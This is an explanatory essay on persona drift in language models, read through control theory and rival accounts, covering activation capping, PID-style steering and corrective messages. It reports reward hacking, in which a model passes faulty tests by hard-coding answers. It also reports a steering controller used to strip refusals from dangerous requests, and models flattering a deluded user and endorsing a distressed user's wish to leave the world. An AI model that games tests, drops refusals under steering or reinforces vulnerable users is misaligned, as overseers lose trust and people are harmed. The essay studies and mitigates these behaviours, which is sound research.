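Suppose the threshold is 5 and the reading is 3. The reading minus the threshold is −2, which is less than 0, so the formula subtracts −2 times v. This raises the reading by 2, to 5. If the reading is 7, the difference is 2. The smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes.

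The name is slightly confusing because the threshold is a floor. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) uses "cap" only for the opposite operation, lowering a reading that is too high.

Activation capping is a one-sided controller. Below the threshold it removes the whole error at once, like a loop with k = 1, and above the threshold it does nothing. Burke's loop corrects errors in both directions, but capping would not correct a model that is too Assistant-like.

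Correcting a single layer had little useful effect, perhaps because later layers can undo the change. Lu and colleagues got the best results by capping 8 neighbouring layers in Qwen 3 32B (layers 46 to 53 of 64) and 16 in Llama 3.3 70B (56 to 71 of 80).

To choose the threshold, they collected 912,000 samples of models answering as the Assistant or as other characters, and tried four percentiles of the readings. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability, and it was close to the average reading for Assistant replies. If readings spread evenly around their average, about half of those from ordinary Assistant replies fall below the threshold, so the method often makes corrections when nothing has gone wrong.

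Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts that gave the model a character likely to help with a harmful request. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent. Such prompts had worked most of the time without capping, so roughly 26 to 35 percent of responses would still be harmful.

The capped models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved the scores. But Lu and colleagues chose the best settings using these same tests, which may make the method look a little better than it is.

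They also replayed conversations in which a model had drifted, applying capping but keeping the user messages the same. In one, Qwen had called a user with delusions about AI sentience "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it expressed doubt and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. In another, Llama had endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, but the capped version recognised signs of serious distress. Fixed messages make the two versions easy to compare, but a real user would have reacted to the capped replies, perhaps by calming down or pushing harder.

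A controller corrects only what it measures. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) tests whether models push back when a user's request for advice warrants it. One fine-tuned model did so in 57 percent of such cases, and capping its activations along the Assistant Axis left the rate nearly unchanged, at 56 to 58 percent. A persona can apparently be Assistant-like enough to avoid correction and still be too agreeable.

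Meek and colleagues applied capping to reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating, for example by writing the expected test answers into its program. They tested Qwen 3.5 27B on coding tasks with deliberately faulty tests, which it could pass only by cheating. It cheated on 27 percent of the tasks, and capping along a "hacking" direction reduced this to 3 percent or less.

Other methods worked just as well as capping. A list of principles in the prompt reduced cheating to 2 percent, although Meek and colleagues expect prompts to lose their effect in long sessions. Adding an optimised vector to every token of the model's reasoning, with no threshold, reduced cheating to zero and raised the share of ordinary problems solved from 75 to 82 percent. A correction therefore didn't need to respond to the size of the error to work well. The main advantage of capping is that it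 alters fewer activations.

Measuring at every token can still be useful. Meek and colleagues noticed that readings along the hacking direction were especially volatile shortly before the model cheated. An average over a whole reply could easily hide a brief spike that a token-by-token controller would detect.

### Steering as proportional control

Most steering is simpler than capping. An engineer collects prompts that bring out an unwanted behaviour and others that bring out a wanted one, averages the activations for each set, and adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations whenever it runs. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, calls constant interventions open-loop because they stay the same when the situation changes.

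Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, interpret common steering methods as feedback instead. They treat the wanted average as the standard and the unwanted average as the perception, which makes the difference between them an error. Adding a multiple of that error is what engineers call proportional control. For a single number, a simplified version of their equation is

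e(k+1) = A × (e(k) − u(k)) + w

Here e(k) is the error at step k, u(k) is the correction, A is the share of the remaining error that passes to the next step, and w is the new error that each step adds. A proportional controller sets u(k) = Kp × e(k), where Kp is a constant. If A is 1, this is the turn-by-turn formula from earlier with different letters, and the error settles at w/Kp. With w = 1 and Kp = 0.25, it settles at 4, because an error of 4 produces a correction of 1, which cancels w.

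An integral term removes this steady error by adding up past errors. The controller adds Ki times their sum to the correction, so the correction keeps growing as long as the error stays above zero. Once the error reaches zero, the stored sum can supply the correction of 1 by itself. The table continues the example with Ki = 0.05.

| Step | Error, proportional term only | Error, with integral term |
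|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.05 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 3.77 | 1.54 |
| 15 | 3.95 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 3.99 | −0.50 |
| 30 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

With the integral term, the error overshoots zero by half a point, because the sum grew large in the early steps and takes time to shrink. A derivative term, Kd × (e(k) − e(k−1)), is supposed to limit this overshoot. It depends on how fast the error is changing and weakens the correction while the error is falling.

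Nguyen and colleagues observed the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 3B. The error levelled off above zero with the proportional term alone. The integral term removed the remaining error but caused a large overshoot, which the derivative term reduced.

In their paper, though, "time" means depth in the network. Each step is one layer, and the count restarts with every token. A steady error is one that persists from early layers to late ones while the model processes a token. Removing that error would not necessarily stop a persona from drifting over twenty turns of conversation.

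Nguyen and colleagues also calculate the errors from averages over training prompts, before anyone talks to the model. The vectors they add are therefore the same whether or not the model has drifted. They use feedback to find good vectors, but the correction during a conversation is open-loop.

In a test of the method, two models continued 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and a classifier measured the share of continuations that were toxic.

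| Model | No steering | Best proportional method | Proportional, integral and derivative terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.17% | 0.68% | 0.51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.80% | 1.21% | 0.72% |

Proportional steering achieved most of the reduction. For Gemma, the extra gain of 0.17 points is smaller than the 0.21 spread Nguyen and colleagues report for each of the two figures. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by 1.8 points for Gemma and 0.8 for Llama.

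### Feedback while a model writes

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, run a controller on live activations, with one step per token. They set a target for a behaviour such as expressing sadness, measure how far each token's activations fall short of it, and keep a running average of recent errors:

ē(t) = (1 − β) × ē(t−1) + β × e(t)

Here e(t) is the current error, ē(t) is the running average, and β sets how quickly old errors fade. Each push has the same strength, but the controller is more likely to push at a given token when the current error and the running average are larger.

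Engineers call this running average a leaky integral because old errors drain out of it. Under a constant error of 4, an ordinary sum would grow without limit, but the running average levels off at 4 and then acts like extra proportional gain. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear model of steering, the leaky integral reduces the steady error but never removes it.

They compared methods that steered the same share of tokens and differed only in which tokens they chose. When only a small share could be steered, their controller changed the behaviour two to three times as much as steering random tokens did. Steering about half the tokens produced 89 to 92 percent of the emotional change from steering all of them. A simpler method that ignored past errors was competitive when more tokens could be steered, so keeping track of past errors helped mainly when few could be.

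Correcting less often also damaged the writing less. In a test of toxicity reduction, steering every token raised perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, from 23.0 to 41.2. When the controller steered half the tokens, perplexity rose only to 23.9.

A controller can also use turns of conversation as its steps. *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (2026) describes a controller that regulates a visitor's resistance rather than a chatbot's persona. In one example, the target is 0.15 and the visitor's resistance over four turns is 0.55, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.49. The error falls only from 0.40 to 0.34, but the errors add up to 1.46, so the integral term keeps increasing the pressure for a change of approach while resistance barely falls.

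### Telling a model what is wrong

Leins and colleagues used ordinary text messages to build a loop around a persona. In each of 1,200 conversations, a model played a student with strong or moderate signs of ADHD who was telling a friend about the school day. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played the student in 300 conversations. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 of them the student's.

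After every four turns, all four models rated the latest stretch on 18 questionnaire items, which gave a combined score from 0 to 54. Leins and colleagues compared three kinds of corrective message:

- a two-sentence reminder to stick to the persona, adapted from the reminders in *Drift No More?*
- the full text of the persona
- two to four sentences of specific instructions, written by a separate model that compared the latest rating on each item with the first one

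They sent the first two kinds of message on a fixed schedule, after the second, fourth and sixth ratings, or adaptively, whenever the score was about 4.3 points or more above or below its first value. They sent the specific instructions only adaptively. The sixth condition had no messages. Each message stayed in the student model's input for one reply.

| Message | Timing | First score | Last score | Cut in rate of drift |
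|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Reminder | fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Reminder | adaptive | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | adaptive | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instructions | adaptive | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers only the decline after the second rating, because no message could take effect earlier. With specific instructions, the student still lost 7.7 points over the whole conversation. About 1.6 of those points were lost after the second rating, at 0.32 per rating, so the student had lost roughly 6 points before the first correction. The instructions nearly stopped the drift but didn't return the persona to its starting point. On average it ended further away than the 4.3 points that triggered a correction, much as a proportional controller under a steady push settles at some distance from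 its standard.

Waiting for an error gave no clear advantage. The adaptive versions sent a median of five reminders or four copies of the persona, compared with three on the fixed schedule, but didn't slow the drift significantly more. Leins and colleagues suggest that a threshold delays the correction until the persona has already drifted a long way. These personas also drifted so reliably that scheduled messages were seldom unnecessary. With a persona that rarely drifts, waiting for an error could avoid many messages.

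The effect of a message also seems to have been brief. On the fixed schedule, scores hardly changed over stretches with a message and fell by about 5 points over stretches without one, although that drop includes the early decline before any messages. Each stretch contained two of the student's replies, and when there was a message, the model had it in its input for only one of them. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model obeying the message for one reply, with no lasting effect on the character.

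### The content of an error signal

The messages differed in how much they conveyed about the error. Suppose the teacher who sees herself as fair has started to neglect half her class. A colleague could urge her to remember what kind of teacher she is, or read her a description of a fair teacher, but she might think she already fits that description. She would learn more from hearing that she has called on the same three pupils all morning.

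In control terms, repeating the full persona restates the standard. The specific instructions also convey how the current behaviour differs from it, and in which direction. Adaptive timing also used a measured error, but only to decide when to send a message, so the student model was never given the error itself.

The trigger also relied on the total score, in which opposite errors can cancel out. If a student should score 2 for restlessness and 2 for forgetfulness but scores 3 and 1, the total is still 4. The separate ratings show that the student is too restless and not forgetful enough.

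However, the ratings may not have made the difference. The model that wrote the specific instructions also had the full persona and the last four messages, so any advice that suited the moment might have worked, even without the ratings. Leins and colleagues also used the same 18 items to write the instructions and to judge the result, so the instructions may have raised the score without making the student more convincing.

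Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the instruction-writing model the same persona and messages but ratings from a different conversation. If its advice worked just as well, the measured error would not explain its success. Researchers would also need to test sending specific instructions on a fixed schedule, which Leins and colleagues didn't try.

### What an added controller reveals about the model

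A persona that stays in character under outside correction may have no corrective loop of its own. The success of capping does show that the Assistant Axis affects behaviour and is not merely a by-product of it, and that the uncapped models were leaving a good deal uncorrected.

We can infer little about a loop inside the model from the size of the improvement. Suppose an inner loop with gain G and an outer loop with gain H share a standard and act on the same variable. Adding the outer loop reduces the effect of a disturbance D from D/(1 + G) to D/(1 + G + H). The effect falls by 75 percent with an outer gain of 3 and no inner loop, and also with an outer gain of 9 and an inner gain of 2.

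If engineers knew the outer gain, they could use it to measure the inner one. Adding an outer loop with a gain of 3 would reduce the effect of a disturbance by 75 percent in a model with no inner loop, but by only 50 percent in a model with an inner gain of 2. The studies above don't allow this calculation, because capping has no single gain and nobody has measured the gain of a message that tells a student to be more forgetful. Capping removes the whole error below the threshold and none above it. Even a clear result wouldn't show whether the model was comparing itself with a standard or returning passively, as a ball rolls back to the bottom of a bowl.

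An inner loop with a different standard would work against the outer one. This may have happened in the small share of cases where McKenzie and colleagues' models got back on topic while still being steered.

### Holding a model to the wrong standard

A more effective outer loop holds a model more firmly to any mistake in the standard. Leins and colleagues took the target for their specific instructions from the first four turns of each conversation, not from the persona's description. If a student started out 10 points too restless, the loop would treat any move towards the intended character as drift and try to reverse it. They write that "stability is not validity" and call for human ratings and separate checks on whether a persona is authentic, since the four models that rated the students had also played them.

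Capping holds every conversation to the same threshold, even those in which a less Assistant-like manner may be appropriate. The emotional-intelligence scores are somewhat reassuring, but they come from only 171 problems. Lu and colleagues claim only that the original replies were clearly harmful, not that the capped ones were the best way to answer a vulnerable user.

A controller works equally well for a harmful target. Nguyen and colleagues also used theirs to make models stop refusing dangerous requests, and all three terms together again did slightly better than proportional steering. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded 94.85 percent of the time with all three terms and 93.26 percent with the proportional term alone.

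## When a character breaks, according to control models and their rivals

A well-designed feedback loop can still fail to control its variable. A thermostat cannot keep a room warm on a very cold night if the heater is too small, or on any night if a lamp is heating the sensor. If a corrective loop holds a model's persona in place, different faults in the loop should make the persona break in different ways. Researchers have rarely looked for such faults in language models, so linking an observed break to one of them usually means reinterpreting an experiment designed for another purpose.

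### How a loop loses control

The most obvious fault is a push larger than the greatest correction the loop can make. Suppose a model removes a quarter of its error each turn, but never more than 1 point:

e(t+1) = e(t) − min(0.25 × e(t), 1) + d

As before, e is the error and d is the push.

| Turn | Error with a push of 0.9 | Error with a push of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.46 | 4.10 |
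| 5 | 2.75 | 4.60 |
| 10 | 3.40 | 7.10 |
| 20 | 3.59 | 12.10 |

With the smaller push, the error levels off at 3.6. With the larger one, the correction is stuck at 1 from the fourth turn on, so the error grows by 0.5 a turn until the push stops. If it stops after turn 20, the error shrinks by 1 a turn for nine turns, then more slowly. A persona with this fault would stay stable under mild pressure but drift without limit under slightly stronger pressure. Two partners who amplify each other could reach that point without anyone intending it, because the push grows as they talk.

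McKenzie and colleagues' steering results look a little like this, since models restarted most often at medium strengths and wrote repetitive nonsense at high ones. But strong steering disrupts the whole network, so the nonsense may not mean that a correction had reached its limit. A better test would increase the pressure on a persona in small steps and look for the point where a steady offset becomes continuing drift.

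A low-gain loop fails less visibly. The persona settles too far from its standard, and doubling the push doubles the offset. It also drifts there slowly. If the loop removes 5 percent of the error each turn, the persona takes about 14 turns to cover half the distance. Ding and colleagues examined the start of a long coding session and found that some models changed almost immediately, others after tens of agent steps, and one hardly at all. An immediate change that then stays level doesn't look like the gradual drift of a low-gain loop.

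Even a strong loop can't correct a deviation its perception misses, because the comparator finds no error. The persona would then drift without apologies or restarts, describe itself just as before, and improve once someone pointed out the problem. Models playing students with ADHD fit this pattern. Their self-descriptions stayed level while observers' ratings fell, and Leins and colleagues nearly stopped the drift by telling the model what had changed. But a model without a loop might follow such instructions just as well.

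People can miss a break too. The software that ran the agent Paul discarded any reply that contained only the standard acknowledgement of a heartbeat. Fraile Navarro calculated that 9 of 37 out-of-character replies would never have reached the user. In 19 of the other 28, the software would have removed the clearest sign of the fault, the acknowledgement at the end. A user who sees nothing wrong doesn't object, so the model loses its outside feedback as well.

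Two conflicting standards pull a persona to a position between them, where neither is met. Luz de Araujo and colleagues watched assigned characters fade towards the default, which could be an example. Paul's case looks different, because nearly all the agents that seemed to have recovered said they were Claude, and none claimed to be a mixture. However, a question about a name forces a choice, and the agents' manner might still have shown a compromise.

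The standard can also shift under sustained pressure. The loop then corrects deviations from the new standard, and nothing returns the persona to the original one. This fault is most plausible in agents that edit their own files or memories.

### Burke on interrupted identities

Burke (1991) asked what interrupts an identity loop in people, although he wanted to explain distress rather than loss of character. Writers in 1960 had worried that mass society would make people anxious by taking away their identities. By 1991, researchers were more likely to blame the demands of having too many identities. Burke argued that in both cases something interrupts the feedback loop that maintains an identity. He named four kinds of interruption: broken loops, interference between identities, over-controlled identities, and the invocation of episodic identities.

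A teacher could experience all four. If she loses her job, the loop is broken because nothing she does can make a class see her as fair. If her own child joins the class, being a devoted mother may interfere with being a fair teacher. If she reacts to every raised eyebrow, she controls the identity too tightly. And if she coaches the school play only in the spring, drama coach is an episodic identity that she has to take up and put down again.

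Some of these failures have rough counterparts in language models. Paul's loop broke when the software stopped sending the description, and an assigned character can interfere with the trained default. Over-control should make a persona swing from one side of its standard to the other, such as from gushing to cold and back. No published study seems to report this, and Simhi and colleagues found that one lapse mostly makes another slightly more likely. Ding and colleagues asked a coding agent to set its task aside for a moment to answer test questions, which may have called up something like an episodic identity.

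Burke's list omits a push that is too strong and a loop that is too weak. Burke also treats a changed identity as a possible result of distress, not as a way for the loop to fail. Distress helps people here because it warns them and adds to the pressure to correct the error. Models can express distress, but the worst breaks that Lu and colleagues recorded were affectionate and calm.

### Instructions that fade

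Two other explanations of broken characters need no standard and no comparison. The older one concerns attention, the operation by which a language model draws on earlier text. For each new token, the model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the model spread them evenly, a persona description of P tokens would have a share of

P/(P + t)

after t further tokens. A description of 200 tokens would get half of the attention after 200 tokens of conversation, 10 percent after 1,800 and 1 percent after 19,800.

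Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, had pairs of chatbots with assigned personas talk to each other. Their analysis suggested that the drift they found was partly due to decaying attention to the prompt. They proposed split-softmax, which increases that attention. A revised version of the paper, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), gives the formula. If the prompt's share of attention is π, the method replaces it with π^c, where c is between 0 and 1, and scales down the rest to match. With c = 0.5, a prompt share of 0.10 rises to 0.32, and each token outside the prompt keeps 76 percent of its weight.

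Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the fading more directly. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same passage of human writing, and compared the model's activations along the passage. Any remaining difference had to come from the prompts. It shrank roughly in proportion to t^−α, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. Evenly spread attention corresponds to α = 1. In trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers, so the prompt's influence fades more slowly than it would with evenly spread attention. At α = 0.6, ten times as much text leaves a quarter of the difference, compared with a tenth at α = 1.

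The prompt's influence also faded in untrained networks of the same design, though more slowly, which suggests that the fading comes partly from the architecture and that training speeds it up. When Xiang increased attention to the prompt enough to cancel the dilution, the fading stopped or reversed.

It is less clear whether this fading makes characters drift. Xiang also tested whether extra attention helps a model follow instructions over several turns. A boost that grew with the length of the text tended to help, but no more than a constant boost of the same average size. If growing dilution were the main problem, the growing boost should have worked better. It also had side effects, such as making the model echo the instruction. Xiang warns that attention weights are a misleading guide to influence, because models often put a lot of weight on a first token that carries little information.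 The main measurements used small models and passages from Wikipedia, not conversations with a character.

In a real conversation, the persona also shapes the replies, which the model then reads. A character can therefore outlast the influence of its description, as Paul did for a turn after a long friendly exchange. Similarly, an out-of-character reply can keep affecting the conversation after its cause has faded.

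A larger gap in the attention account is that a trained persona is in the weights, which don't change during a conversation, rather than in the prompt. The models that Lu and colleagues tested drifted in some conversations even though they had no system prompt to fade. Fading instructions could explain why a model playing HAL 9000 turns back into an ordinary assistant, but they don't explain drift away from the ordinary assistant.

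### Working out who is speaking

Marks and colleagues offer another explanation, the persona selection model. In their view, training leaves a language model with a range of hypotheses about who the Assistant is, not one fixed character, and the conversation makes some of these hypotheses more likely. Models sometimes comply with harmful requests after reading many examples of an assistant doing so because the examples act as overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything.

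*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes a related argument by the writer nostalgebraist, who thinks developers never defined the assistant coherently, so models fill in the character from assorted patterns in their training data. If so, this character should be fairly easy to displace, because little in a conversation would be inconsistent with it.

Evidence of this kind adds up on a scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two hypotheses:

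log-odds = starting log-odds + evidence from each message

Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that it is writing the Assistant rather than a mystic, and each message in the conversation is three times as likely if the speaker is the mystic. In natural logarithms, the log-odds of the mystic start at −6.91 and rise by 1.10 with each message.

| Messages | Log-odds for the mystic | Probability of the mystic |
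|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.91 | 0.1% |
| 2 | −4.71 | 0.9% |
| 4 | −2.51 | 7.5% |
| 5 | −1.41 | 20% |
| 6 | −0.32 | 42% |
| 7 | 0.78 | 69% |
| 8 | 1.88 | 87% |
| 10 | 4.08 | 98% |

Every message carries the same amount of evidence, but the first four raise the mystic's probability by 7 percentage points and the next four by 79. Someone reading the conversation would see a steady Assistant and then a different character within a few messages.

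After ten messages the log-odds are 4.08. Neutral messages wouldn't bring the Assistant back, because a message that is equally likely from either character doesn't change the log-odds. Bringing them below zero would take four messages that each favoured the Assistant three to one.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a more careful version of this equation. They showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of an assistant answering yes or no to questions such as whether it would say a certain statement. All the answers matched one persona, for instance a narcissist or someone who believes life has no meaning. The researchers then measured how likely the model was to answer a further question in the same way. In some runs they also steered the model towards or away from the persona. Their equation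 is

log-odds = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α)

Here b is the starting log-odds, m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and a and γ set how much steering and examples count. The exponent makes each additional example count for less than the one before. (This α is unrelated to Xiang's.)

If b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the persona becomes the more likely one when the square root of N passes 6, which happens after 36 examples. If steering adds 3 to the log-odds, the square root only has to pass 3, which happens after 9. So a small change in a model's activations can greatly reduce how much text it takes to change its character.

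The model's answers followed the predicted S-shape, changing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. The predicted and observed numbers of examples at the crossover had a correlation of 0.97. Two other models of similar size gave similar results.

These experiments were much simpler than a conversation, because all the examples favoured one persona and the question format never changed. A good fit also doesn't prove that the model represents hypotheses about who is speaking, since a model that copied the pattern of earlier answers could produce a similar curve. Under either explanation, though, the character changed abruptly and nothing corrected it towards a standard.

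### What each account predicts

The table gives each account's predictions for a persona under pressure. Most are inferences, because neither Burke's theory nor the work on attention was written for these comparisons.

| | Control loop | Fading instructions | Inference about the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | no drift without a push | drift, even with meaningless text | no drift unless the text says something about the speaker |
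| Hostile or agreeable pressure | resists both, if it perceives both | tone makes no difference | depends on which character the exchange suggests |
| Sudden or gradual change | gradual, levelling off, unless the push exceeds the limit | gradual, fastest at the start | slow at first, then sudden |
| After the push ends | returns during neutral turns | no return | returns only with evidence for the old character |
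| Restating the persona | helps if the standard was missing; otherwise, naming the error helps more | helps for a while, and longer restatements help more | helps unless the opposing evidence is too strong |

These processes could also occur together in one model. Its instructions might fade while evidence for another character builds up, and a weak control loop might slow both.

### Length and the kind of text

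ContextEcho, the benchmark by Ding and colleagues, is the best test so far of whether length alone makes a persona break. Most models were less assistant-like after a real coding session than after meaningless filler of the same length, so length alone doesn't seem to be the cause for trained personas. The same seems true of a prompted persona, since fifteen of Paul's heartbeats did no more harm than one.

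Compaction replaces old text with a summary, so it should have helped if a growing transcript had been weakening the effect of the model's instructions. Over 169 compactions, the average gap between the real session and the filler changed by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 3.

The source of the text mattered more. Sessions from Anthropic's Claude Code shifted the same model about twice as far as sessions from OpenAI's Codex. This fits the inference account well, because a transcript shows how its assistant talks, and a model reading it may infer that it should talk the same way. In the comparison of 23 models, every model read a session Claude had written, so some may have been picking up Claude's manner instead of losing their own. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested how far all 23 models drift when reading their own words.

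The inference account explains the timing less well. If evidence had kept accumulating over hundreds of turns, the gap should have grown, but it was present at the first measurement and then shrank slightly. Most of the evidence may have come early, since the thousandth debugging message reveals little about the speaker that the tenth didn't. A flat gap is also consistent with a control loop that has settled at a steady offset.

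Models also differed widely. Averaged over twelve points in the session, the gap was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5, about zero for Claude Opus 4.1, and −0.15 for Command R7B, which became slightly more assistant-like. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none. A control theorist could attribute these differences to loop gain, and a supporter of the inference account could attribute them to the starting odds. Neither explanation is informative until someone measures the gain or the odds separately and uses them to predict the drift.

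These shifts were mainly in the models' manner and in how readily they expressed preferences. The models still answered questions about who they were much as before, so the shifts were not character breaks in the usual sense. The measured size of the shift also depends on the judging model. For Claude Sonnet 5, the main judging model found an average gap of 0.165 over all 57 sessions, but five judging models disagreed about whether the gap was positive or negative.

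The practical effects were also mixed. When asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting, four Anthropic models broke this instruction more often after a coding session. Some models from other companies followed it but wrote far longer answers. When the models continued a coding task with tools, the earlier session helped, probably because it contained the file names and error messages they needed.

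### Pressure that feels like approval

No published study seems to compare hostile and agreeable pressure of equal strength, but the case studies by Lu and colleagues show how friendly a damaging conversation can be. In one, a user told Qwen 3 32B that it was more than a pattern matcher. Qwen hedged at first but became more encouraging as the user became more convinced, and it continued to encourage them after they mentioned that family members were worried. It wrote, "You're touching the edges of something real."

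A controller that measured the persona by the user's reaction would have detected little error, because the user was delighted. It would have failed because its perception was faulty, however strong its corrections were. But Burke's loop should resist flattery that doesn't fit the standard, and Qwen had begun by disputing what the user believed about it. The text also included the family's worries, which were a sign that something had gone wrong.

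On the inference account, the model's own replies may be the important evidence. Each reply that agrees with the user becomes part of the transcript, and it is more likely to have come from a visionary companion than from a careful assistant. Hostility could have the opposite effect if the Assistant answers politely, because the exchange becomes further evidence of a patient Assistant. Researchers could check this by keeping the user's messages the same and varying only whether the model's earlier replies agreed with them.

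In another of the conversations, Llama 3.3 70B first told an increasingly attached user that its main goal was to provide assistance, and later claimed never to have interacted with anyone like them. Its position on the Assistant Axis declined slowly, which seems to be evidence against a sudden switch but may be compatible with one. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering along a direction in activation space changes the log-odds roughly in proportion to the steering strength. If the Assistant Axis works similarly, a model's behavior could change suddenly even as its position on the axis changes at a constant rate.

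Averages can also make sudden changes look gradual. Suppose the persona drops from 10 to 0 in a single turn in each of 15 conversations, on turn 1 in the first, turn 2 in the second, and so on. The average then falls in a straight line by 0.67 a turn. The smooth curves that Lu and colleagues report for 100 conversations per subject, like those from the simulated students, could hide similar breaks, which would be visible only in the individual conversations.

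A simple return to a standard can't easily explain Qwen's recovery from playing a crooked information broker, because its position on the axis fell again when the user asked about the broker's background. The slow return would fit an account in which evidence for the Assistant had to add up. Qwen refused the fake passport request in only half of the reruns, which would also make sense if the broker and the Assistant had become about equally likely. The rises and falls on the axis could also be direct responses to each message.

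### Harm after a drift

In Lu and colleagues' experiment with 275 roles, the first reply's distance from the Assistant predicted harmful answers on the next turn only moderately well. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for about 15 to 27 percent of the variation. Models close to the Assistant very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the results varied widely because some other characters are harmless.

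The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. A controller that measured only distance would register about the same error for both. The inference account explains the difference easily, since a model that infers it is writing a demon will write what a demon would say. A control theorist could reply that a persona needs several standards, including one for harmlessness, and that the demon is further from the harmlessness standard. This is reasonable, but it would mean that distance along the single axis is a poor measure of the error in Burke's loop.

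### Restating the persona

If instructions lose influence because they make up a smaller share of the text as a conversation grows, repeating them should help roughly in proportion to their length. Repeating a 200-token description after 1,800 tokens of conversation would raise its share of evenly spread attention from 10 to 18 percent. The experiments by Leins and colleagues only partly fit this prediction. Repeating the full persona slowed the drift more than a two-sentence reminder did, but a few sentences about what had gone wrong worked far better than either, despite being much shorter than the full persona.

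Ding and colleagues returned nearly all the models to their most assistant-like scores with even less text. After a session of roughly 30,000 characters, they inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens that reminded the model it was an AI assistant and showed it one correctly formatted answer. At four characters per token, the session was about 7,500 tokens long, so the exchange made up around 1 percent of the text.

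This doesn't show that the exchange repaired a damaged persona. The reminder included a statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences, and some test questions were about preferences, so it practically supplied the answer. It also raised the scores of models that had hardly drifted. When Ding and colleagues tested other strict formats, the exchange helped no more than a similar one that didn't mention the persona.

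Control theory can explain why specific corrections work so well, because they name the error. The inference account can explain this too, because a direct statement about how the character behaves is stronger evidence than a general reminder. Paul's quick recovery is harder for the inference account to explain. The agent had already treated Paul as somebody else, which should count as evidence that it wasn't Paul, yet it spoke as Paul again as soon as the description came back. On the inference account, the system prompt would have to outweigh everything the agent had just written. That is possible, since developers train models to prioritize system prompts, but the control account only has to assume that a standard went missing and returned.

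### Long chats in deployed products

Developers have acknowledged problems with long chats for years. Microsoft launched a Bing search chatbot in February 2023, and some early users soon reported hostile or lovestruck replies. The company said in a blog post that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or reply in a tone its designers hadn't intended. It said that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone. Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns, but relaxed the limit within days.

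In August 2025, OpenAI also acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could weaken as a conversation got longer. In February 2026, Marks and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, emphasized content more, citing the work on the Assistant Axis as evidence that certain kinds of conversation, such as emotional ones, could make a model drift.

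These statements don't favour any one account. A five-turn limit leaves less time for errors to grow, instructions to fade or evidence to build up, so it should help whichever is the cause. Microsoft's remark about tone fits inference better than fading instructions, but a model could also mirror a user's tone by responding directly to each message.

Long chats also differ from short ones in subject. Someone in a three-hour chat is more likely to be lonely, or working on a large program, than someone with a quick question about units. If a company finds more failures in long chats, the subject may therefore be the cause. Lu and colleagues separated the effects of subject and length on a small scale, using conversations of up to 15 turns on each subject. Developers could make the same comparison with real chats hundreds of turns long if they recorded when each break occurred instead of averaging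 over the chats.
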